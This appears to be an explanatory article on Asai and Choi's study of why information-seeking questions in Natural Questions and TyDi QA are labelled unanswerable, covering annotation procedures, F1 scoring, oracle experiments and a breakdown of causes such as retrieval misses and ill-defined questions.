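# Asai and Choi on why information-seeking questions go unanswered, and when a model should abstain

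## What does "unanswerable" mean in Natural Questions and TyDi QA?

Question answering is the part of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Researchers train and score these systems on datasets of questions whose answers people have marked by hand. Two of the best known are Natural Questions, which Google built from queries to its search engine, and TyDi QA, which covers 11 languages. In both, annotators looked for each answer on a single Wikipedia page (the evidence page), and at least half the questions in each dataset have the label "unanswerable".

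A model trained on such data has to learn when to answer and when to abstain, meaning to decline because it lacks the knowledge or evidence. What it learns depends on what the label "unanswerable" means. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) examines why so many questions had been given that label and how much trouble they caused the models of the day. Akari Asai was at the University of Washington and Eunsol Choi at the University of Texas at Austin. They posted the paper in October 2020 and published it in August 2021 at ACL-IJCNLP, a leading conference in computational linguistics. Choi had also worked on one of the datasets, and the author notes in *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) list Choi, then at Google Research, under modeling. Asai and Choi's study began while Choi was visiting Google AI.

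### Questions from people who do not know the answer

Both datasets consist of information-seeking questions, written by people who want the answer and don't yet have it. Much of the earlier work used a different kind of question. For the Stanford dataset SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed crowdworkers a Wikipedia paragraph and had them ask and answer up to five questions about it. The interface disabled copying and pasting and repeatedly reminded them to use their own words, but people who can see the answer still tend to echo the text around it.

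Clark and colleagues counted the words that a question shares with the 200 characters around its answer. On average, English questions share 1.52 words in XQuAD, a set drawn from SQuAD, and 0.38 in TyDi QA. Matching words therefore helps a system more on SQuAD-style data. People who don't know the answer also ask less specific questions. "What is sugar made from?" could be a request for a chemical formula or for the name of a plant, and the questioner may not have noticed the two readings.

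A SQuAD question is written from a paragraph that contains its answer, whereas an information-seeking question is written first and someone must then find a page for it. That page may not answer the question, which is the consequence that matters most for the "unanswerable" label.

### From a query to a label

One query in Natural Questions, "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd", is about the American television drama This Is Us. It entered the dataset in the typical way.

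Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, started from queries of eight words or more that several users had sent to Google within a short period. They kept those that fitted one of a few grammatical patterns, such as "when" followed by a form of "be" and a later verb. They then ran each query through Google, discarded it if the top five results included no Wikipedia page, and otherwise paired it with the highest-ranked Wikipedia page. For the DVD query that was the page on the show's second season. An annotator from a pool of about 50 then worked through three stages, taking 80 seconds on average:

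1. The annotator judged the question alone, before seeing the page. A good question asks for a fact. A bad one is ambiguous, incomprehensible, a request for an opinion, or dependent on a clearly false presupposition. Bad questions went no further and got no answer.
2. For a good question, the annotator looked for the long answer, the earliest element on the page with enough information to infer the answer. This was usually a paragraph, though tables and lists also qualified. The annotator marked "no answer" if the page did not answer the question, and also if the information was there but scattered over several elements.
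3. Inside the long answer, the annotator marked a short answer if there was one: a name, a date, a set of such items, or a plain yes or no.

The DVD query asks for a date, so it should pass the first stage. It fails the second because the page doesn't give the date, so it entered the dataset as unanswerable. Asai and Choi searched the wider web and found the answer, September 11, 2018. The Natural Questions paper was in the journal's April 2018 submission batch, so the user quite possibly asked before the DVD was on sale, and perhaps before anyone had announced it.

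For TyDi QA, Clark and colleagues had native speakers write the questions. Each writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked something that the snippet did not answer and that the writer really wanted to know. The link could be loose: a snippet about apples might prompt a question about the disease that killed Steve Jobs. The team then searched Google with the question, restricted the results to Wikipedia in the same language, and took the top page. Annotators picked the paragraph that answered the question, or recorded that no single paragraph did, and then picked the shortest satisfactory span inside it. (Clark and colleagues call these the passage answer and the minimal answer; they correspond to the long and short answers of Natural Questions.)

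Two design choices made TyDi QA questions more likely to be unanswerable. The team removed tables, long lists and infoboxes (the panels of facts beside an article) to focus on running text, so a fact that appeared only in an infobox counted as absent. Each question could also be answered only from Wikipedia in its own language. Annotators found an answering paragraph for 76% of the Arabic questions but only 24% of the Kiswahili ones. Clark and colleagues attribute such differences to how much content each language has on Wikipedia.

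### Unanswerable by accident and by design

Asai and Choi compare the two datasets with SQuAD 2.0, the version of SQuAD that added questions without answers. The figures are for the training sets.

| Dataset | Short answer | Long answer only | Unanswerable | Average paragraphs per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.2% | 14.7% | 50.1% | 131.3 |
| TyDi QA | 34.8% | 5.4% | 59.9% | 41.1 |
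| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.6% | – | 33.4% | 1.0 |

Crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 on purpose. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) asked them for up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph alone could not answer. Each question had to mention things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked for the name of the treaty, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer. The training set has 130,319 questions, of which 43,498 are unanswerable questions of this kind. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 more from the development set by hand and found that 93 were unanswerable from their paragraph.

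The whale treaty presumably has a name, so even in SQuAD 2.0 "unanswerable" only means that a particular text lacks the answer. That text is one paragraph, and whoever wrote the question had read it and made sure the answer was missing. In Natural Questions, by contrast, the annotator has a little over a minute to decide whether the answer is anywhere on a whole page chosen by a search engine.

### A label for a question and a page together

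In Natural Questions and TyDi QA, "unanswerable" means that an annotator who was given a question and a particular page did not mark an answer. The same question could get a different label with another page.

The most direct evidence comes from *XOR QA* (Asai, Kasai and colleagues, 2020), a companion project that also included Choi. Professionals translated unanswerable TyDi QA questions from seven languages into English, and annotators then looked for answers in up to ten English Wikipedia articles per question. The share of questions with a short answer rose from 50% to 72% overall, and from 42% to 82% in Bengali. For instance, a Korean question about who was prime minister of France in 1993 had no answer in Korean Wikipedia but a clear one in English Wikipedia.

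The gain reflects both a richer source and more effort, since the annotators had ten articles to read instead of one and earned bonuses for persistence. But a large share of the "unanswerable" questions did have answers in Wikipedia, and the remaining 28% may still have answers elsewhere. Annotators found answers to only 44% of the Telugu questions, partly because many ask for details such as the postal code of a local district, which English Wikipedia rarely gives.

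The label doesn't prove that there is a hidden answer either. Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019), in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, looked at 100 unanswerable items from Natural Questions and found that 20 were not questions, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour. The label can also be wrong about whether the page contains an answer. Experts who rechecked a sample of Finnish and Russian items from TyDi QA agreed with an annotator's "no answer" 85% of the time, and in the rest the annotator had missed an answer that was on the page.

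### How the scoring treats abstention

Because single annotators miss things and disagree, the evaluation sets use several. Natural Questions has five annotators per question, and the question counts as answerable if at least two of them give an answer. TyDi QA has three, and again two must find one. The threshold matters more than it may seem. Suppose a share $p$ of all annotators would mark an answer on some page. The chance that at least two out of five do so is

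$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4,$$

which passes one half at about $p = 0.31$, a figure that follows from a calculation by Kwiatkowski and colleagues. So a page on which two annotators in three see no answer will, more often than not, count as answerable in the evaluation. In the training set, where one person reads each page, the same pair would more often than not carry the label "unanswerable". Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that split votes come largely from answers that one reasonable reader would accept and another would question.

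With the answerable questions settled, the score is F1, which combines two quantities. Let $a$ be the number of answerable questions, $g$ the number of questions for which the model gives an answer, and $c$ the number of those answers that are correct. Precision is $P = c/g$, the share of given answers that are right. Recall is $R = c/a$, the share of available answers that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

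$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{g+a}$$

If 50 of 100 questions are answerable, a model that answers 40 of the 100 and gets 30 right has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of about 67%. If six of its ten wrong answers were to unanswerable questions, abstaining on those six would lower $g$ to 34 and raise F1 to about 71%. Abstaining on all 100 questions would reduce both $c$ and F1 to zero.

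A correct abstention thus earns nothing in itself and helps only by keeping a wrong answer out of $g$. (For short answers TyDi QA also gives partial credit when the model's span overlaps the annotator's, and it averages the scores over the ten languages other than English.)

SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, gives full marks for every correct abstention, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9 F1 on the test set, the percentage of questions there that are unanswerable. Under the same rule, that system would score around 60 on a set with as high a share of unanswerable questions as TyDi QA's training data. Clark and colleagues designed TyDi QA's scoring to prevent this.

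### Versions without the unanswerable questions

Many researchers who use these datasets never see the "unanswerable" label. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made an open-domain version of Natural Questions, in which a system searches all of Wikipedia instead of reading one supplied page. They discarded the evidence pages and kept only questions with short answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. The training and development questions together amount to less than 30% of the original training set.

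Many later papers adopted this setting, according to Yen, Gao and colleagues (2023) in *MoQA*. Yen and colleagues restored the questions with longer answers but still left out the unanswerable ones, reasoning that many of them become answerable once a system can search. That is a fair reason not to reuse the old label, which has no meaning without the page, but it would also have been a reason to annotate those questions again.

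Alongside the main TyDi QA task, Clark and colleagues released a simplified "gold passage" version to allow comparison with SQuAD-style datasets and reuse of their code. This version gives the model only the paragraph that contains the answer and leaves out the unanswerable questions.

Every question in both versions has a known answer, so a model can never raise its score by abstaining and is not penalized for being unable to abstain.

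## How much did models lose by not knowing when to abstain?

In the full versions of both datasets, a model loses points when it answers an unanswerable question or withholds a correct answer. Asai and Choi measured this loss with oracle experiments, giving existing models part of the solution and recording how much F1 rose.

Asai and Choi gave models two hints. The gold type indicates whether a question has a short answer, only a long answer, or no answer. A model with this hint gives its best guess on every answerable question and abstains on the rest. The gold paragraph is the long answer, so the model only has to find the short answer inside it.

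Asai and Choi tested two systems on Natural Questions, ETC and RikiNet, both within 3% of the best results in January 2021. Ainslie, Ontañón and colleagues (2020) designed ETC to read longer inputs than a standard language model could. RikiNet predicts the answer type separately and uses the prediction to adjust the scores of its candidate answers. For TyDi QA, they used the dataset's own baseline, multilingual BERT (mBERT), an older general-purpose model trained on text in many languages.

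### What the hints were worth

These are the F1 scores on the Natural Questions development set:

| System | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| RikiNet | 75.2 | 59.3 |
| RikiNet with gold type | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| ETC | 75.8 | 57.4 |
| ETC with gold type | 84.6 | 62.5 |
| ETC with gold paragraph | – | 62.4 |
| ETC with both | – | 68.3 |
| Single annotator | 73.4 | 57.5 |
| Annotators combined | 87.2 | 75.7 |

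For long answers, the gold type alone closes about 77% of the gap between ETC and the combined annotators (8.8 of 11.4 points). For short answers, the two hints help about equally, and together they close about 60% of the gap (10.9 of 18.3 points). Some of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in where an answer starts and stops. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, they got 11 different correct short answers.

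The pattern in TyDi QA is similar. Providing the gold type raises mBERT's long-answer F1 from 65.2 to 78.5 (a human annotator scores 79.9) and its short-answer F1 from 54.3 to 60.8.

A model given the gold type answers exactly as many questions as have answers, so its precision, recall and F1 are equal. ETC's score of 84.6 therefore means that its top-ranked paragraph was right for 84.6% of answerable questions. Without the gold type, ETC found only 72.2% of the long answers. So for about 12% of answerable questions, it ranked the right paragraph first but didn't return it.

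Error counts from another system point the same way. Wang, Shou and colleagues (2020), in *No Answer is Better Than Wrong Answer*, built a reader on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, and tested it on the same 7,830 questions. It made 2,009 mistakes on long answers:

- It abstained on 838 answerable questions.
- It answered 725 unanswerable questions.
- It picked a wrong paragraph for 446 answerable questions.

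So 78% of the mistakes were about whether to answer at all.

### Perfect and imperfect abstention

An oracle shows how much perfect decisions would improve scores, but a real system may not be able to make them. Wang and colleagues tried to get some of the gain without an oracle. They trained a second model to estimate whether each proposed answer was correct, using the answer, its context and the first model's internal scores. Long-answer F1 rose from 73.0 to 75.9 and short-answer F1 from 58.2 to 61.3. The long-answer gain is about a third of what ETC gained from the gold type, though the comparison is rough because the underlying readers differ.

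The second model mostly made the system more cautious. Answers to unanswerable questions fell from 725 to 534, but mistaken abstentions rose from 838 to 927. It also reduced wrong paragraphs from 446 to 334, mainly by withholding bad guesses on answerable questions.

The gold type can't provide this last benefit, because it makes a model answer every answerable question even when its best guess is wrong. This is why ETC's short-answer precision fell from 67.5% to 62.5% with the hint, while recall rose from 49.9% to 62.5%. Suppose that ETC could instead answer exactly when its best guess was right. With $a$ answerable questions, it would give $0.846a$ long answers, all of them correct, for an F1 of

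$$\frac{2 \times 0.846a}{0.846a + a} \approx 0.917.$$

The same calculation gives about 0.769 for short answers. Both figures are above those of the combined annotators. So the oracle experiments, if anything, understate how much perfect abstention would help, since they remove the questions whose page has no answer but leave those the model answers wrongly.

F1 may also understate the practical loss, because in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one. If 90% of the answers given have to be right, Wang and colleagues' first model finds only 36.9% of the long answers and 19.0% of the short ones. The second model raises these figures to 52.7% and 25.8%, a much larger improvement than the gain in F1.

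### The comparison with human annotators

Asai and Choi write that, with both hints, existing models "easily outperform a human annotator". The comparison is uneven because the annotator had to decide unaided whether the page contained an answer, and the model with the gold type didn't. The experiment shows that abstention and paragraph selection account for much of the models' shortfall. To test whether the models read better than people once these problems are removed, someone would have to give the annotators the same hints.

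ETC beats the single annotator on long answers even without a hint, by 75.8 to 73.4. The scoring rule explains at least some of this gap. Under the two-of-five rule, the best policy is to answer whenever roughly a third of annotators would, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of labels can learn to approximate that policy. A single annotator reports only one judgment, and the 80.4% precision and 67.6% recall suggest that annotators abstain too often for this rule. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had already pointed out that a trained model could beat a single annotator this way.

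The human scores are also less certain than the models' scores. Kwiatkowski and colleagues collected 25 annotations each for only 302 questions. To get the combined score, they pooled 20 annotators, gave the most popular answer if at least eight had marked an answer, and scored the result against the other five. The 77% and 60% above depend on this small sample. In TyDi QA, Clark and colleagues scored one annotator against just two others and called the result a "lesser estimate" of human performance. Real human performance is probably higher, so mBERT with the gold type is probably more than 1.4 points behind.

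### How well could models predict answerability?

Asai and Choi then looked only at how well systems decide whether a page answers a question. They compared full question-answering systems with a BERT classifier that saw only the question. The full systems were again ETC and mBERT, with Retro-Reader, a strong system of the time, used for SQuAD 2.0. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

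| | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commoner label | 58.9 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| Question only | 72.7 | 70.2 | 63.0 |
| Full model | 82.5 | 79.4 | 94.1 |
| One annotator against another | 78.9 | 86.9 | – |
| One annotator against the majority | 85.6 | 94.0 | – |

(Because of the two-of-five rule, the commoner label in the Natural Questions development set is "answerable".)

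The question-only classifier does surprisingly well given that the label describes a question and a page together. In both information-seeking datasets, it achieves more than half of the full model's improvement over always choosing the commoner label. To see what the wording gives away, Asai and Choi sampled 50 Natural Questions examples that both the classifier and ETC had got right:

- About 32% were too vague or weren't valid questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language".
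- About 13% contained a telltale phrase. "Which of the following would result in an snp?" is presumably an exam question that has lost its options.
- About 14% required complex reasoning, often to compile a list or find a maximum, as in "top 10 air defense systems in the world". A single paragraph rarely answers such a question.

The vague and invalid questions are easy to classify because annotators reject them before seeing the page, so the classifier has the same information the annotators had. A model can therefore get a good part of its accuracy by recognizing poor questions, without learning to check whether a page supports an answer.

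ETC's answer-type predictor did no better than the question-only classifier. Asai and Choi infer that most of ETC's calibration came from the scoring procedure. ETC attaches a confidence score to each answer. The official script uses the labels of the questions it is scoring to find the threshold that gives the highest F1, then drops the answers below it. Fitting a threshold to 7,830 questions gives only a small unfair advantage, but a deployed system has to set its threshold in advance, perhaps for quite different questions.

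### Why SQuAD 2.0 is different

In SQuAD 2.0 the question alone is less informative, but the question and paragraph together are enough for 94.1% accuracy. Rajpurkar and colleagues' crowdworkers made their unanswerable questions look like answerable ones, so a classifier has few vague queries or telltale phrases to use. But the crowdworkers often wrote these questions by inventing an entity or contradicting a stated fact, and a model can usually detect the mismatch when it has only one short paragraph to check.

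A page may answer a real query only partly, or satisfy one reader but not another, and the relevant passage may be one of more than a hundred. High accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 is therefore weak evidence that a model will generally abstain when it should. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) also cites earlier findings that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 do poorly on questions from other sources.

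### Are the models wrong, or the labels?

Pairs of annotators agree on whether a Natural Questions item is answerable only 78.9% of the time. ETC matches the official label 82.5% of the time, 3.1 points less often than a single annotator matches the majority. That gap probably overstates the difference, because the annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. By this measure, ETC was about as good as a person at predicting the label.

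When about 31% of annotators would mark an answer, the official label is close to random. The gold type reveals whether the question was labeled as having an answer, which even careful reading could not. Some of the oracle's 8.8-point gain on long answers must come from such cases, and no real system could achieve that part of the gain.

Label noise is only part of the explanation, though. The combined annotators had no hint and still scored 87.2, so a model that accurately predicted a large group's judgments could do much better than ETC. Plain labeling errors also matter, including for newer models and other datasets. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) examined cases where their answerability detector had failed and found the label was wrong in 26% of them.

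The model accounts for more of the error in TyDi QA than in Natural Questions. Two annotators agree with each other 86.9% of the time, and one agrees with the majority 94.0% of the time, while mBERT reaches 79.4%. Some of the difference between the datasets comes from the choice of systems, since ETC was near the top of the Natural Questions leaderboard and mBERT was only a baseline.

A stronger model did remove most of the gap. *Poolingformer* (2021) presents a system for long documents that reached 79.1 F1 on TyDi QA long answers without the gold type, slightly more than mBERT achieved with it. On Natural Questions the same design reached 77.5, about seven points below ETC with the gold type. This is roughly what we would expect if better reading could fix much of the problem in TyDi QA, while more of the problem in Natural Questions came from disagreement over what counts as an answer.

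## Why did the questions go unanswered?

A question can lack an answer because of how someone asked it or because of the page paired with it, and accuracy scores can't distinguish the two causes. Asai and Choi therefore took 800 questions for which the original annotators had unanimously found no answer, and tried to answer them by searching the whole web. They drew 450 from the Natural Questions development set and 350 from TyDi QA's: 100 each in Japanese and Korean, and 50 each in Bengali, Russian and Telugu.

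### How they sorted the questions

The annotation instructions have four steps:

1. Translate the question if it is not in English.
2. Decide whether it is valid. A question that is too vague or ambiguous goes into a class of its own, and the work on it ends there.
3. Look for the answer on the evidence page. If a paragraph contains it, the original annotators overlooked it.
4. Otherwise, search Google, record any answer and its source, and classify the question by the kind of answer it needs.

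Asai and Choi first labeled 100 of the English questions and agreed on roughly 70%. After they settled their disagreements, agreement on new samples rose above 90%, and they labeled the other 350 individually. For TyDi QA they recruited five native speakers, who searched in English as well as in their own language. With five speakers for five languages, each question probably had only one reader, and the paper gives no agreement figures for the TyDi QA labels.

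The order of the steps affects the totals. A vague question with an irrelevant page has two problems but counts only as vague. No step covers false premises, so an annotator would record one only if they happened to notice it.

### The six causes

Asai and Choi use "retrieval miss" for a valid question whose page has no single paragraph that answers it. They divide these misses by the kind of answer required:

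- A factoid question asks for a short fact. The query about the DVD release of This Is Us belongs here.
- A non-factoid question needs a longer explanation, such as the difference between a Bernese and a Swiss mountain dog.
- A multi-evidence question requires facts from several paragraphs or articles. "How many states in india have at least one international border" is an example, and the page that came with it was the general article on borders.

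The other three classes cover problems with the question or the annotation:

- An ill-defined question leaves the reader guessing what the person wanted. "The judds love can build a bridge album" names a record but asks nothing about it.
- A false premise is an untrue assumption, as in "what harry potter movie came out in 2008". The sixth film's release had moved to 2009.
- An overlooked answer was on the page all along. The article on the film Independence Day says who played Will Smith's girlfriend (Vivica A. Fox), but the annotators missed it.

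The table gives each cause as a percentage of the questions in its row.

| | Questions | Factoid | Non-factoid | Multi-evidence | Ill-defined | False premise | Overlooked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 450 | 25 | 20 | 6 | 38 | 3 | 8 |
| Bengali | 50 | 68 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| Japanese | 100 | 61 | 11 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Korean | 100 | 57 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
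| Russian | 50 | 50 | 6 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Telugu | 50 | 74 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 12 |

(The Telugu row adds up to 102. If the other five figures are right, the factoid share is 72%.)

Retrieval misses make up 51% of the Natural Questions sample and between 72% and 88% of the TyDi QA samples. Most of the difference comes from ill-defined questions, which are more common in Natural Questions. People often type a few keywords into a search engine, whereas Clark and colleagues asked the TyDi QA writers for actual questions.

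The 38% for ill-defined questions is higher than the original annotation would suggest. Asai and Choi note that the Natural Questions annotators rejected 14% of all questions as bad. Even if all of those were in the unanswerable half of the dataset, they would make up only about 28% of it. Asai and Choi may have been stricter than the annotators, or ill-defined questions may be more common among the unanimous cases.

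*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* includes an earlier breakdown of 100 unanswerable items from the same development set. Besides the 20 that were not questions, it lists 7 that were incomplete or open-ended, 4 that were vague, and 3 with a reference nobody could resolve, such as the "here" in "how do i get to Warsaw Missouri from here". These four groups together make up 34%, close to Asai and Choi's 38%. False presuppositions account for 2%, compared with their 3%.

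Asai and Choi consider overlooked answers relatively rare and take this as a sign of the datasets' quality. That seems fair for Korean, but less so for Bengali, where 9 of the 50 questions had an answer on the page that all three annotators missed. Even in English, five people missed the same answer about one time in twelve. Oversights are probably more common outside the unanimous cases. Clark and colleagues rechecked single Finnish and Russian judgments and put oversights at 15%, compared with 4% in Asai and Choi's Russian sample.

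The TyDi QA samples are also small. With 50 questions, sampling error can move a share near one half by about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 5 points for 450 questions. The contrast between Natural Questions and TyDi QA is too large for sampling error to explain, but it could explain many of the differences among the five languages. Asai and Choi acknowledge that the classes can also overlap. A single paragraph somewhere on the web may answer a question they classed as non-factoid, in which case the search failed to find it.

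### Where the missing answers were

For the factoid misses, Asai and Choi recorded where they found an answer:

| | Answers found | Infobox or table on the same page | Another Wikipedia page | Outside Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 119 | 2.5% | 21.8% | 75.6% |
| Bengali | 40 | 22.5% | 67.5% | 10.0% |
| Japanese | 60 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Korean | 54 | 24.1% | 55.6% | 20.4% |
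| Russian | 23 | 43.5% | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| Telugu | 23 | 17.4% | 21.7% | 60.9% |

(The paper prints 119 as the number of Natural Questions answers outside Wikipedia. The percentage and the row total imply 90.)

For Natural Questions, the main limitation was Wikipedia itself. English Wikipedia is large, so the missing facts tended to be of kinds it doesn't cover. Asai and Choi found them on fan sites, film-location guides and shopping pages.

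Some of these answers are weak. The recorded answer for the number of pages in Around the World in 80 Days is 130, from an Amazon listing for one paperback edition, and for the main types of meat eaten in the UK it is "beef", from a street-food website. A careful annotator might reject both, so the 25% for factoid misses probably includes a few questions that are too vague to have one answer.

In most of the TyDi QA languages, the search more often picked the wrong page. One Japanese question asks how old the American football coach Vince Lombardi was when he died. Google returned the page of a voice actor who played a character called Vincent, although Japanese Wikipedia has an article on Lombardi that gives the answer, 57.

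Nearly a quarter of the TyDi QA answers (46 of 200) were in an infobox or table on the original page. "Retrieval miss" is a misleading name for these cases, because the search had found the right page but the dataset's builders had then removed the part with the answer.

Asai and colleagues later tested one remedy, searching English Wikipedia, on a much larger scale in XOR QA. Overall, 72% of the questions had short answers, but that figure includes questions that TyDi QA had already answered. The training set contains 31,500 questions, 4,500 in each of seven languages, for which a TyDi QA annotator had found no answer. About 48% of these had short answers in English Wikipedia, ranging from 29% in Telugu to 57% in Arabic and Bengali.

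A separate 3,500 questions from the same sample each had two annotators instead of one, and the share for these was 60%. So the first annotator missed many answers that were available. Asai and colleagues describe a trade-off in which adding articles makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but also more likely that the reader misses it. Their annotators had an average of 387 paragraphs to search per question. To help them, a ranking model put the five most promising paragraphs first, and about 70% of the answers came from these.

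For some languages, searching elsewhere is the only option. *AfriQA* (Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to ten African languages, using French as the second language for two and English for the rest. Fon and Bemba had no Wikipedia, so every question in them would have been unanswerable under TyDi QA's rules. For Swahili, *AfriQA* reused questions that TyDi QA had left unanswered.

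### Questions with no source at all

Asai and Choi have no class for questions that truly have no answer. For a small number of short factual questions, they found no source even after searching dozens of web pages, and they counted these as factoid retrieval misses. Examples include questions about the main crop of Onuru, an Indian village, and the father of the Bangladeshi scientist Abdus Sattar Khan. The multi-evidence class may also contain unanswerable questions, because annotators were told to use it for very complex questions they couldn't find an answer to.

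Such cases were more common in languages with less text online. In Telugu, the annotator found sources for 23 questions but classed about 36 as factoid misses, which suggests that roughly a third had no source. (The paper's counts don't match exactly, since the Bengali row lists 40 sources for 34 factoid misses, so this is only a rough estimate.)

A failed search doesn't prove that there is no answer. One of the English questions without a source asks how many career blocks the basketball player Hassan Whiteside has, which is a standard basketball statistic. In XOR QA, Asai and colleagues left the questions without answers out of the evaluation because nobody can read millions of documents to confirm that an answer is absent.

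*Question Answering for Privacy Policies* classifies 3% of the sample as unlikely to have an answer anywhere, including "what guides Santa home after he has delivered presents?" Another 12% were unlikely ever to have an answer on Wikipedia. The annotators did not run a search, so both figures are judgments about what one would find.

### False premises or unverified ones?

Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) seem to contradict these results in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*. They examined 100 unanswerable questions from the Natural Questions development set, again with unanimous "no answer" labels. They attributed 30% to an unverifiable presupposition (a background assumption the annotators could not confirm) and only 6% to retrieval failure. Asai and Choi attributed 3% to false premises and 51% to retrieval misses.

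The most likely explanation is that the two teams checked the questions against different evidence. Kim and colleagues used only the linked Wikipedia page, while Asai and Choi searched the web. Any "when" question presupposes that the event happened, so the DVD query assumes that the season came out on DVD. Kim and colleagues would count that assumption as unverifiable if the page never mentions a DVD. Asai and Choi found the release date elsewhere and called the same question a factoid miss.

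Kim and colleagues note that a presupposition may be verifiable outside the page, and they word their system's explanations as "we could not verify" instead of calling the assumption false. In 19 of their 30 cases, the presupposition came from the question word, as it does in the DVD query. Some of the 30 do rest on false assumptions. For example, "what is the stock symbol for mars candy" has no answer because Mars is not publicly traded. But many would probably count as retrieval misses after a web search, though this is an inference because neither team classified the same questions both ways.

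Differences in definitions and sampling widen the gap further. Kim and colleagues count a retrieval failure only when the page is unrelated to the question, not when a relevant page lacks the answer. One example is an article on the Safe Schools Coalition Australia retrieved for a query about when the Salvation Army came to Australia. They also looked only at questions with words such as "who" or "when", which excludes most bare keyword searches. Their percentages include only the cases on which both annotators agreed, and agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.586, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

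Independent evidence supports the low figure for outright false premises. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) report in *CREPE* that fewer than 5% of Natural Questions items contain a false presupposition under their definition, probably because the queries were heavily filtered. The rate was 25% on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A typical question there is "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that power plants store current.

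The rarity of questions with false premises in Asai and Choi's sample is therefore weak evidence about how often people ask them elsewhere. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* that reasoning models still fail to challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions.

### The advice to dataset builders

The first of Asai and Choi's three recommendations is to look beyond the text of Wikipedia, to other websites and to structured sources such as Wikidata, a database of facts that covered roughly 15% of the queries. This would address the factoid misses, which make up a quarter of the Natural Questions sample and at least half of each TyDi QA sample. It would also make annotation harder, because annotators tend to overlook more answers when they have more pages to search.

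The second suggestion is to repair ill-defined questions instead of only labeling them. Asai and Choi found that small edits could fix many of them, and they suggest that annotators make the edits or ask a follow-up question. For Natural Questions, this could affect more items than any other change. However, annotators cannot ask the people who typed anonymous search queries what they meant, so they would have to guess. A dataset of repaired questions would also give models less practice with the vague questions people type.

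The third is to let a system combine several documents and write an answer in its own words, instead of copying a passage from one page. Non-factoid and multi-evidence questions, which make up 26% of the Natural Questions sample and 38% of the Russian one, often need this. However, free-form answers are harder to score than copied passages, which can be compared with the annotator's choice.

Some later datasets kept TyDi QA's one-page format. Riley, Shakeri and colleagues (2025) collected 28,197 questions in ten language varieties of West Asia and North Africa for *TyDi QA-WANA*. The share for which most annotators found no answer ranges from 47.9% in Farsi to 82.7% in Tajik.

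Riley and colleagues attribute the high shares of unanswered questions mainly to small Wikipedias, which have fewer and shorter articles. Size can't be the whole explanation, because their questions in four spoken varieties of Arabic all draw on the same Arabic Wikipedia, yet 49.2% of the Egyptian questions and 69.6% of the Algerian ones have no answer. The difference may come from the topics people chose or from how well the search engine handles each dialect.

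## When should a model abstain, and when should it search again?

Knowing why a question went unanswered helps decide what a system should do with it. Asai and Choi used their labels to check which causes the models handled worst. All of these questions had the label "unanswerable", so any answer counted as an error. The table compares ETC with the question-only classifier on 442 of the Natural Questions items.

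| Cause | Questions | Question-only error rate | ETC error rate | ETC errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | 112 | 33.9% | 24.1% | 27 |
| Non-factoid | 87 | 16.9% | 22.9% | 20 |
| Multi-evidence | 29 | 27.5% | 18.5% | 5 |
| Ill-defined | 165 | 8.5% | 7.2% | 12 |
| False premise | 14 | 42.8% | 14.3% | 2 |
| Overlooked answer | 35 | 47.2% | 48.6% | 17 |

ETC made about 83 errors, of which 52 (63%) were on retrieval misses and 17 (20%) on overlooked answers. In some of the overlooked cases, ETC had found the right answer but was marked wrong because the annotators had missed it. Ill-defined questions are the largest group but account for only about 14% of the errors, since ETC can usually recognize them from their wording.

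Most of the errors were on reasonable questions paired with a page that didn't answer them. One person asked who sang "Angel of My Life", but the page was about "My Life", a Billy Joel song. The ETC model answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence. Asai and Choi attribute this mistake to the words shared by the question and the page.

Seeing the page reduced errors on factoid questions but not on non-factoid ones, where ETC did slightly worse than the classifier. The difference is only about five questions, so it could be chance. Or a page on the right subject may contain plausible text even when no paragraph answers the question.

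### How confident should a model be before it answers?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and abstaining earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - c(1-p)$ points from answering, so it should answer only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

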